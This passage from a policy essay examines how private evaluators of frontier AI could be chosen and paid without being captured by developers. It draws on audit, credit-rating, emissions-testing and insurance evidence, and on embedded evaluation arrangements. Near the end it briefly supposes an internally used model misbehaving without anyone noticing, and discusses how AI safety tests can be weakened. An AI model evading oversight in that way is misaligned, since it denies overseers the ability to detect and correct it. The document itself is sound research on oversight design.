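- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

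The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit (all pollutants) | 29% | about 5% |
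| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but backchecks found that 59% did. The invented readings clustered just under the limit, probably because suspiciously low readings would have attracted more attention. The new rules greatly reduced this clustering but didn't end it.

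Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. They reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. This makes it unlikely that the scheme succeeded by attracting more honest firms. It is also evidence against extra income alone making auditors more honest, since a firm could have used the money to do better work at all its plants.

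About six months after the last audits, the plants with assigned auditors also had lower average emissions than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the gap to 0.11, although the researchers believe those readings were genuine.

Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved its toughest responses for extreme violations. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity more than 70% of the time. For readings less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest audits changed what plants did when they had reason to fear the results, so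 an AI regulator's honest reports may achieve little if the government is unwilling to act on them.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show which part of the package worked, because every plant in the treatment group got all of it. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they also doubted that some parts would work alone. Auditors could take the higher pay without measuring anything if nobody checked their readings. Backchecks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit.

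The evidence on two of the parts, the accuracy bonuses and the backchecks, is weaker. Reported pollution at plants with assigned auditors jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. Since actual emissions at these plants were probably falling, the jump suggests that the bonuses made reports more honest. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing of the bonuses, so something else may have changed that year. They also found that an audit firm reported more accurately at plants under the old system after one of its clients under that system had received a surprise backcheck, which suggests that the prospect of checking matters by itself.

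Under its old rules, Gujarat limited how long a firm could audit the same plant and threatened to decertify dishonest auditors. Neither rule prevented widespread false reporting while plants chose and paid their auditors.

A government designing a regulatory market should therefore be wary of expecting the full effect from only the cheapest part of the package. For example, assigning regulators to developers might achieve much less if nobody repeated the regulators' tests.

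### From factories to frontier developers

Backchecks worked in Gujarat because two competent teams measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. Both used standard equipment at the same place, typically about ten days apart. Methods for testing AI models are less settled, and how dangerous a model appears depends partly on how hard and how skilfully the testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, so two honest teams can disagree. A government that cut a regulator's pay after every disagreement would punish some honest regulators and might push all of them toward the same unimaginative tests.

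Planted flaws may work better than backchecks for AI, since the government would know in advance what the regulator should find. Duflo and colleagues considered the theory behind such tests and judged backchecks a good substitute in Gujarat, where pollution varied from one reading to the next. With an AI model, planting a hidden flaw may be easier than agreeing on a correct reading. Backcheckers could also re-examine a regulator's records to see whether it ran the tests it reported and whether it left out any bad results.

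The small number of AI developers and regulators is another obstacle. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, enough to rank auditors by accuracy and pay them accordingly. If five frontier developers shared three qualified regulators, each regulator would produce only a few verdicts a year, and luck would determine much of the ranking. Random assignment would still stop developers from picking the regulator they liked. But a regulator would know it was likely to be assigned the same developer again soon, so it might hesitate to antagonize it.

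A new regulator also has to learn how a developer trains its models, stores its records and makes decisions. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that assignments longer than a year may be better where an auditor needs time for this kind of learning. Longer assignments give a developer more time to befriend its regulator, but the developer still can't dismiss the regulator.

A backcheck of a frontier model could also mean giving a second organisation access to highly valuable trade secrets. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that require access to a model's inner workings, partly because the information is so sensitive, and that private auditors under public oversight handle more routine work. Fewer private organisations would then hold developers' secrets, but the public bodies would need staff able to do the tests.

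The plants were also small, with less than about $2 million in capital each. Frontier developers can afford far larger inducements, so an arrangement that protected auditors from a textile factory's influence for two years might not protect a regulator from the influence of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Duflo and colleagues warn that even in Gujarat, the benefits might fade if the backcheckers began colluding with the auditors.

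### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit ratings offer evidence from a market with few auditors and rich clients. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and a better rating lets the borrower pay less interest. Investors once paid for these ratings, but Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

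Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the four-year gap as a natural experiment, comparing Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general change in the bond market can't easily explain the rise, because the study measured S&P's ratings against Moody's ratings of the same bonds.

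The average increase was modest, about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in interest, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. But S&P raised its ratings only on bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because they were likely to bring higher fees or because their issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This suggests that the agency was responding to its clients' interests. That is a bad sign for frontier AI, where a regulator would have few clients, each with a great deal to gain.

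Other studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that business interests can influence ratings. One compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one, and found a wider gap where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Another examined a single agency's ratings of complex debt securities and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them.

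The rise in ratings that Jiang and colleagues found may, however, reflect better information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examined the switches by Moody's and S&P and found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults, and quicker to do so, after they started charging issuers, possibly because issuers tell more to an agency they pay.

If that is right, developers could cooperate less with a regulator they don't pay. But a regulatory market has another way to get information, whoever pays, because the law can make access a condition of releasing a model. Credit ratings are also easier to test than judgments about AI safety, because bonds default often enough for investors to learn which agencies to trust. An AI regulator could approve dangerous models for years before anyone found out.

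Fear of losing their reputation should keep hired auditors somewhat honest, since a report from an auditor known to lie is worth little. This incentive is strongest when the company paying for the report needs outsiders to believe it. In a regulatory market, though, even a lenient regulator's approval satisfies the law until the government revokes the regulator's licence.

Making the users of a rating pay for it doesn't remove the conflict of interest either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes evidence that investor-paid ratings can favor the clients' existing investment positions, although scrutiny by more sophisticated investors in the rated company reduces this bias. Businesses that have built products on an AI model would have a similar reason to want it approved, so it wouldn't be ideal for them to pay its regulator.

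### Five ways to pay for AI evaluation

The arrangements and proposals for AI differ on two separate questions: who chooses the evaluator and where the money comes from.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Source of money | Main pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | The developer | The developer | Fear of losing the contract |
| Industry pool | An independent fund | Several developers | Contributors could leave or reduce their payments |
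| Clearinghouse | A federal body | Fees from developers that opt in | Developers could stay out |
| Government money | A public body | Taxpayers, or a compulsory levy | Politics and budget cuts |
| Philanthropy | Evaluator and developer, by agreement | Donors | Donors' preferences, and developers' control of access |

#### Direct payment: Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would evaluate its frontier models from inside Anthropic. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming the models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building this capacity over five years.

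*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Anthropic's announcement that it will fund the evaluator's work directly. Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. It also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

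Anthropic deserves credit for pointing out the weakness in its own arrangement, but Accenture still depends on it. Anthropic chose the evaluator and pays it, and the lack of a pooled fund doesn't fully explain why it had to do both. A developer can pay for an evaluation and let an outside body pick the evaluator. It can also pay in advance, so that it can't withhold money after an unwelcome finding. Duflo and colleagues note that a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies required payment up front.

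The two companies also do a lot of other business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A harsh evaluation of Claude could therefore damage Accenture's own business of selling and using it. This resembles Arthur Andersen's position at Enron, although there is no evidence that Accenture has softened any finding. After Enron, US law restricted the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would have to cover evaluators that are also major customers of the developer.

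The agreement does show that a developer is willing to spend heavily on evaluation. The agreement is voluntary, but California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). If a law accepted arrangements like this one as proof of compliance, the conflict of interest would be much more serious.

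#### An industry pool

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay assessors on behalf of all developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the initial funding, and an independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would have been between $10 million and $50 million for each of the top companies, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

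The plan breaks the direct link between a developer and its assessor. An assessor that criticised one contributing developer would still be eligible to assess the others, and to assess the same developer again later. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a set period, punish developers that retaliate, and give assessors a protected way to report interference.

Their suggested contribution now looks small. Anthropic's $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, four times the top of their range, although Anthropic's money covers building new capacity as well as individual evaluations. If the pool offered much less than a developer would pay directly, it might struggle to attract the best evaluators.

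The pool is vulnerable because contributors can leave. If it depends on voluntary payments from a handful of companies, it has a reason not to offend them as a group, even if no single company can choose its assessor. The Gujarat experiment shows how auditors behave when a neutral pool pays them, but the researchers raised the money for that pool themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether a pool stays neutral when polluters finance it. A legal duty to contribute, at a rate developers couldn't negotiate, would remove much of the pressure.

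#### A clearinghouse that assigns evaluators

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that a federal body choose the evaluator. This clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign auditors to particular audits.

Of the designs proposed for AI, this one is closest to the Gujarat reform because it combines assigned auditors with shared funding. It might not produce the same results without something like the backchecks, because an assigned auditor can still be careless or accept favours. The clearinghouse would be well placed to organise these checks, since it would see reports from many auditors and could send a second auditor to the same developer.

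But the fee structure is "opt-in", so a developer that expected a bad report could decline to take part, just as some of the dirtiest plants in Gujarat seem to have avoided submitting audits under the old system. Developers would find the scheme much harder to avoid if they needed a clearinghouse audit before releasing a model or selling it to the government. The bills and laws that require or reward private verification mostly let developers choose the verifier, so a clearinghouse would need legislation to change that.

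#### Government money

If the government pays private regulators from public funds, it can withhold payment from a regulator that misses a violation, which fits the vigilant incentives that Bova and colleagues recommend. A regulator paid this way can also displease a developer without losing income.

The regulator then has to keep the government's goodwill instead. A minister who wants a national AI company to succeed, or who dislikes a particular developer, could pressure the regulator through its budget. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent US Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and they present private auditors under federal oversight partly as a response. But if a federal body controls who gets the work, some of that influence could reach the auditors too. Multi-year funding would help, as would a levy paid to the regulators outside the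 annual budget.

#### Philanthropy

METR has the clearest policy among evaluators against taking developers' money. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It relies on foundations and individual donors, with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office.

Still, METR accepts large amounts of free model use from developers, which it needs for its evaluations and research. A developer that disliked a report could in principle withdraw this free use, and a charity might struggle to pay full price. The policy also leaves developers in control of METR's access to their next models.

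Going without developers' money makes it harder to hire staff. METR's founder, Barnes, explains that judging developers' increasingly complex safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work at those developers, so METR has to compete with the developers to hire them. Donations would have to grow a great deal to fund a whole market of private regulators, and Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient.

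An organisation can also become dependent on a donor who supplies much of its money. Single grants have become large. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $22.7 million for the group, which tracks AI progress, from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after $8.5 million in April 2025. An organisation with one main donor has a reason to study what that donor cares about and to avoid conclusions the donor would find absurd.

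A donor's influence over an evaluator differs from a developer's influence over its auditor, because the report usually isn't about the donor. A donor worried about AI could even encourage evaluators to exaggerate danger, which developers would be quick to point out. Evaluators can reduce this risk by having many donors, as METR does, and by publishing the donors' names and any stakes they hold in developers.

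### Could an insurer do the job instead?

LawAI's alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance, which would pay people harmed by their models. The developer would still choose and pay its insurer, which is a potential conflict of interest, but LawAI argues that the insurer has its own capital at risk. It has to pay the claims if it wrongly judges a developer to be safe, whereas a verification company may lose some reputation if it wrongly approves a model.

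Insurers have helped run safety inspections before. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association grew into TÜV, a system of bodies that now inspect products from cars to medical devices.

LawAI argues that insurance can make people more careful if they were already taking too little care, despite the common objection that it makes them careless because someone else will pay for the damage. For example, making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but the homeowner has no reason to count that benefit. A company that insures the whole street does, so it may pay for precautions that no single homeowner would. AI developers may similarly neglect safety research that would mostly benefit others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025)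 also considers other reasons why developers might take too little care, including the race for market share and the chance that they couldn't pay for the damage they cause.

#### When inspection pays

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not taken from any of these sources, shows when an insurer would bother to inspect. Let $k$ be the yearly cost of inspecting a developer properly, and let $\Delta q$ be the amount by which inspection lowers the yearly probability of a disaster. Let $L$ be the most the insurer would have to pay, and $\lambda$ the probability that a court would hold the developer liable. Inspection saves the insurer money when

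$$\lambda\,\Delta q\,L > k$$

Suppose inspection costs $10 million a year and lowers the annual risk of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, and the developer would certainly be liable. With $1 billion of coverage, inspection saves the insurer an average of $5 million a year, so it isn't worth the cost. With $5 billion of coverage, it saves $25 million and is worth the cost. But if the victims had only a 30% chance of winning in court, that saving would drop to $7.5 million, and the insurer would do better to skip the inspection.

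Liability law largely determines what an insurance mandate can achieve. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, US developers are generally liable only if they fail to take well-established precautions that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. That is hard for victims to prove in a new field with few established precautions. An insurance mandate would therefore need a stricter liability rule alongside it.

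#### Disasters too large to insure

The calculation also shows why insurance works poorly for the worst disasters. If a disaster would cost the public $1 trillion, the inspection above would be worth $5 billion a year to society, but it would save an insurer with $5 billion of coverage only $25 million. The insurer would have no financial reason to spend $100 million on a better inspection, even if that made everyone else much safer. Requiring unlimited coverage by law wouldn't fix this, because an insurer can't pay out more than it has.

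Trout (2024) proposes that governments insure these risks in place of private insurers. Developers whose models exceed a certain amount of training compute would have to join a programme that charged each of them according to its risk. The government could then use these charges to influence developers. But someone would still have to assess each developer's risk, and someone would have to choose that assessor. Trout also accepts that a government can't pay for an existential disaster either, so its financial exposure gives it no extra reason to prevent one.

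Investors could supply more private capital through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a version in which investors put up money, receive interest from the developer, and lose the money if a defined AI catastrophe occurs. A separate legal entity holds the money as collateral, so payment doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent. Bondholders would care about the developer's safety, but they would probably still rely on someone else to inspect the developer.

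#### Prices without a record of losses

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that insurers could price these risks anyway, since the US government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. The government could require the same for severe AI risks. Such estimates would be useful for planning but depend heavily on the scenarios chosen, and competing insurers could choose optimistic ones to win a developer's business.

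An insurer that did this might go undetected for a long time. At a 1% yearly risk of disaster, an insurer that never inspected anything would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. Its managers could collect bonuses for a decade and then leave. Boiler and home insurers see enough accidents to learn which precautions work, but an insurer covering a few frontier developers might see none before a catastrophe.

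Some insurers want less exposure to AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* describes how AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. If insurers refused to cover frontier developers, a strict insurance mandate would amount to a ban on development. Lawmakers would then be under pressure to lower the required coverage, which would weaken insurers' reason to inspect developers.

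#### Insurers' record as regulators

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this market took about 20 years to mature. Even then, insurers had not developed ways to verify what their customers were doing, which would have let them reduce risk as well as charge for it. The paper describes the same problem in AI, where insurers often can't tell which models a customer uses or whether its claimed safeguards exist. The paper is mainly about businesses that use AI. An insurer with only a few frontier developers as customers could examine each one more closely, but it would need the same access and scarce expertise as any other regulator.

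Developers could instead insure each other. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, funded by the frontier companies, that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests making developers share liability for each other's disasters, which could lead them to form a mutual like the ones that insure many large US law firms. Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch the others, and would know better than any outside insurer what to look for.

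A mutual would also belong to the companies it was supposed to restrain. They would all want to prevent disasters they had to pay for, but they would also want to keep compliance costs low and ignore harms for which no court would hold them liable. Rivals might use reviews to slow each other down or learn each other's secrets.

Insurance is a more promising source of money and scrutiny for harms that are common enough to price and small enough to cover. The insurer could hire the evaluator itself, and it would want an accurate report because mistakes would cost it money. But an insurer doesn't pay for losses above its coverage limit, so it has less reason to want accuracy about larger disasters. The case for having a public body assign the evaluator and pay it from a compulsory fund is strongest for those disasters, provided that someone also checks the evaluator's work.

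## Does competition between private regulators protect their independence?

Whether competition protects a private regulator's independence depends largely on whom the regulator has to please to win business. When car owners in New York could choose who tested their emissions, testers with more rivals nearby passed more cars, probably by cheating. If a public body assigns each developer a regulator, the developer can no longer choose among rivals. Hadfield and Clark consider that choice essential because they expect regulators that can lose customers to keep inventing better and cheaper tests.

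### The case for competition

Hadfield and Clark point out that companies invest billions in making AI more capable, while investment in tools for governing it is tiny. Governments aren't designed to take the financial risks that new technology requires, so they want venture capitalists to invest in several kinds of regulator at once.

In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, seven private regulators check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one convenes jury-like panels to judge test cases. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts, and a company picks one whose licences cover the countries where it wants to sell. This could raise standards, since a company that wants to sell everywhere needs a regulator that satisfies the strictest country. Hadfield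 and Clark acknowledge that the company could also lobby that country to relax its standards.

Competition gives the government alternatives too, and without them it can't credibly threaten to withdraw a regulator's licence. Hadfield and Clark also expect regulators to watch for rivals that cheat to gain market share. But developers keep most testing of unreleased models confidential, so regulators may not see a rival's cheating.

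Bova and colleagues also hope that a large group of regulators would be hard to capture, but their model doesn't test this, because its regulators never take each other's customers.

### Why more regulators can make capture easier

The number of regulators a developer has to win over depends on the rules. Suppose, as an illustration, that each licensed regulator has a 10% chance of being lenient, independently of the others. If five regulators must all approve a model, the chance that all five are lenient is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. If the developer needs only one approval and can choose who gives it, the chance that it can find a lenient regulator is

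$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^5 \approx 41\%$$

With ten regulators to choose from, the chance rises to 65%. Licensing more regulators makes it harder to capture the whole market, but a developer doesn't need to do that if it can choose its regulator.

Competition can also change how regulators behave. An honest regulator gives up business that leniency would have won, and it may do so because exposure would cost it future profits. Let $d$ be the chance of exposure, $V$ the future profits at stake and $v$ the value of the business that leniency would win. Honesty pays when

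$$dV > v$$

Competition can lower a regulator's future profits ($V$) by cutting its margins, and raise its gain from leniency ($v$) by giving a dissatisfied client somewhere else to go. For example, suppose a regulator has $200 million of future profits to lose and a 20% chance of being exposed if it is lenient. It would lose an average of $40 million by being lenient, so it wouldn't take that risk to keep a $10 million contract. If competition cut its future profits to $30 million, the average loss would be only $6 million, and leniency would be profitable.

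Bova and colleagues accept that developers would probably pay more to regulators they expected to judge them favourably. But they think this could be offset, because developers may also pay extra for a prestigious regulator, especially if a competitor can show its users that its evaluation was more reliable.

### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages, car dealers and petrol stations to test vehicle emissions. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so testers can't compete by charging less. Most of them also service and repair cars, so a loyal customer is worth far more to them than the test fee. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that car owners were 11% less likely to return to a facility the following year if it had failed their car.

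Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010 and counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles. After they controlled for mileage, model, age and neighbourhood, each extra rival was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. The first rival had roughly three times that effect. Only 7% of cars failed, so for each extra rival, a facility passed about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The researchers estimate that competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

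Higher pass rates don't prove cheating, so the researchers looked at where the effect appeared and where it didn't.

| Facilities or cars | Change in pass rate for each extra rival |
|---|---|
| Established facilities | about +0.07 points |
| Facilities in their first year | about +0.29 points |
| Facilities that test only their owner's fleet | no increase |
| Cars from before model year 2001 | about +0.25 points |
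| Cars from model year 2001 onward | almost none |
| Luxury cars | no clear change |

The difference between older and newer cars is the best evidence of cheating. A mechanic can erase fault codes from a car's computer just before the test, but this also resets indicators that show whether the car has checked its own systems. The rules allowed older cars to have two indicators unset and newer cars only one, which made the trick much easier on older cars. The result for luxury cars is also consistent with cheating, since their owners were less likely to switch facilities.

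Bennett and colleagues caution that they can't prove causation, because the number of rivals in a place isn't random. Having to attract customers at all may matter more than having one more or one fewer rival. Fleet-only facilities don't have to attract customers, and their pass rate was about four percentage points lower than that of other facilities, a much larger gap than the one associated with any single rival. But fleet vehicles may have been in worse condition.

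In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its testers, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Evidently this wasn't enough to stop competition from encouraging leniency.

### A third credit rating agency

Fitch was long a minor rating agency beside Moody's and S&P. Its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, and it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used those differences to study how Moody's and S&P responded in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011).

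Where Fitch had a larger market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings explained less of the variation in bond yields. S&P's ratings also predicted default less accurately. In one estimate, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. The ratio was only 2.2 when Fitch's share was high.

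Shopping for ratings probably doesn't explain this. Moody's and S&P rate essentially all publicly issued, taxable US corporate bonds, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't escape an unwelcome rating by refusing to buy it. Becker and Milbourn think the likelier cause is that competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation would bring. If they're right, stopping developers from shopping around for a regulator wouldn't remove all the pressure on regulators' standards.

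However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, conclude that competition doesn't inflate ratings. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. This makes the bond evidence weaker than the emissions evidence, where the pattern also shows how the testers probably cheated.

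The evidence from ratings of government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS seems to have used relatively lenient ratings to gain market share. Stronger regulatory pressure on the agencies weakened any tendency to inflate ratings for market share, which is encouraging for a regulatory market backed by a capable government.

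Competition has also improved some judgments. Becker and Milbourn cite a study that found ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P entered a market that had only one agency. They also cite evidence that competition had good effects among analysts who forecast companies' performance for investors. Those investors pay for the forecasts indirectly and soon learn whether a forecast was right, whereas a bond rating may take ten or twenty years to prove right or wrong.

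### Two examiners at the same bank

Regulators can apply the same rules differently even when firms aren't shopping for a lenient one. Many US banks with state charters have both a state and a federal supervisor, which take turns examining them on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare the two supervisors' ratings of the same banks.

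Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. The leniency seems to have been harmful, since banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government assistance where state regulators were more lenient relative to federal ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the weight state regulators gave the local economy and, to some extent, to their smaller resources. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

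This shows that supervisors applying the same rules can differ in strictness, though it doesn't directly test competition, because a bank couldn't choose which supervisor carried out its next examination. It also shows that having both supervisors examine the same banks can reveal such differences, which the researchers couldn't have measured otherwise.

### What decides whether rivals compete on quality or leniency?

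Whether competition protects independence depends first on who chooses the regulator. Competing regulators try to please whoever hires them, and in the basic regulatory market developers do the hiring. Developers might seek out strict regulators if their customers or insurers insisted on it, but a developer that only wants legal permission to release a model has no reason to choose a strict one.

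It also matters how quickly poor work is discovered, and discovery is even slower in AI safety than in bond rating. The New York results suggest that competition does less damage when tests are harder to manipulate. Many AI tests are easy to weaken without falsifying anything, because a tester can spend less time trying to make the model misbehave.

Hadfield and Clark want governments to consider rules that make it easier for developers to change regulators. Such rules also strengthen a developer's threat to leave, so they are riskier before the government can tell good regulators from bad ones.

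The last condition is who sets the standard. New York specified the test, so a lenient tester generally had to cheat, and an undercover inspector might catch it. A private AI regulator would design its own tests, so it could choose easy ones without breaking any rule. A precise outcome set by government would limit this, but a phrase such as "high confidence" leaves plenty of room for leniency. If the government specified every test, though, regulators would have little left to invent, and the main argument for competition would disappear. The government could instead require a minimum set of tests and let regulators compete to add better ones.

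Price rules can have a similar side effect. Bennett and colleagues warn that fixing prices at a low level may remove legitimate ways for firms to compete and push them toward illegal ones. A central fund that paid every AI regulator the same fee but let developers choose among them would look a lot like New York's emissions market. The reformed audits in Gujarat also had a flat fee at first, but the plants couldn't choose their auditors.

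### Few developers and few evaluators

New York had thousands of testers and millions of customers, whereas frontier AI has a handful of large developers, and only a few organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, have much experience of testing their models. Hadfield and Clark accept that a market with only two or three developers would struggle to support competing regulators. Each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them.

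A New York garage that failed a car lost at most one customer, but a regulator with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if either left.

Takeovers can also reduce the number of independent evaluators. Anthropic hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific in 2023 to examine how its systems might speed up work on biological weapons, and Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024. A specialist firm that joins a large consultancy may acquire new conflicts of interest, because its owner has many other clients. Deloitte isn't a frontier developer, however, and nothing suggests that the purchase changed Gryphon's findings.

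Bova and colleagues note that large regulators might buy small ones and, more worryingly, that AI developers might buy regulators. They point out that the hope of a lucrative sale can encourage start-ups to innovate. But a regulator's founders who hoped to sell to a developer would have a reason to stay on good terms with it. A government could ban developers from owning regulators and review other takeovers before they go ahead.

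Bova and colleagues suggest paying new regulators to enter the market. This would ease the shortage, but newcomers need careful watching. New York's newest testers responded most strongly to competition, probably because they had few loyal customers and often went out of business, three-quarters of them within two years. A new AI regulator might be safer with extra checks in its early years and a guaranteed first assignment, so that it didn't have to win one by being lenient.

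### Keeping several regulators without letting developers shop

Assigning regulators to developers stops developers from shopping for a lenient regulator, but if the assignment is purely random, regulators also lose the reward for inventing better tests. The government could give more assignments to regulators with better records, so that they compete to impress the government. This only works if the government can measure their performance well, since otherwise it would reward the wrong regulators.

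If developers keep the right to choose their regulator, the government can make it harder for them to use that right to find a lenient one. It could require contracts to last several years and forbid developers from changing regulators during an assessment. It could require a regulator that loses a client to tell the government why and pass its records to the next regulator. It could also require developers to disclose every regulator they had approached, so that they couldn't quietly collect opinions and keep the most favourable one. These rules might leave a developer stuck with an incompetent or unfair regulator, so it would need a way to appeal.

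Capping the share of a regulator's income that can come from one client works badly in such a small market. Suppose five developers pay equal fees, regulators have no other income, and no client may provide more than 25% of a regulator's revenue. Every regulator then needs at least four of the five developers as clients. If each developer hires only one regulator, only one regulator can meet the cap, and it has no competitors. For five regulators to meet it, each developer would have to hire four of them. Income from smaller AI companies or other industries would ease the problem, as long as those clients didn't depend on the same developers.

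Having several regulators is more useful if two of them examine each developer. If 10% of regulators are lenient and the government assigns two independently, the chance that both are lenient is 1%. But their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because their staff may share blind spots. Choosing regulators with different methods and backgrounds would help more than adding another regulator.

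A second regulator also creates more chances to block a safe model by mistake. If each wrongly blocks 5% of safe models, and either can stop a release, together they block nearly 10% of safe models. The government could send disagreements to a third reviewer instead of treating every objection as final. Two full examinations would cost about twice as much as one and expose the developer's secrets to more people.

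A cheaper version would have two regulators take turns examining each developer, as in banking. Each would know that the other would soon examine the same developer, and the government could check whether one was consistently more lenient. With only a few developers to compare, the government might need years of reports to tell whether a difference was due to leniency or chance.

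## Can evaluators work inside a developer without being captured by it?

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested frontier models shortly before release, over a connection the developer controlled. A few now work inside developers, with access close to an employee's. They have found weaknesses that an outsider could hardly have seen, and METR has published sharp criticism of Anthropic, which gives METR's team desks and laptops. But in METR's November 2026 assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and no law stops Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

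A private regulator would need similar access no matter who chose or paid it, so the terms of these early arrangements are worth examining.

### What tests of a finished model miss

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. These tests show what a model does when given a task. Long before releasing a model, though, the developer may use it internally to write code, run experiments and help train its successor, and the tests reveal little about that use. The danger depends partly on which systems the model can reach and whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved.

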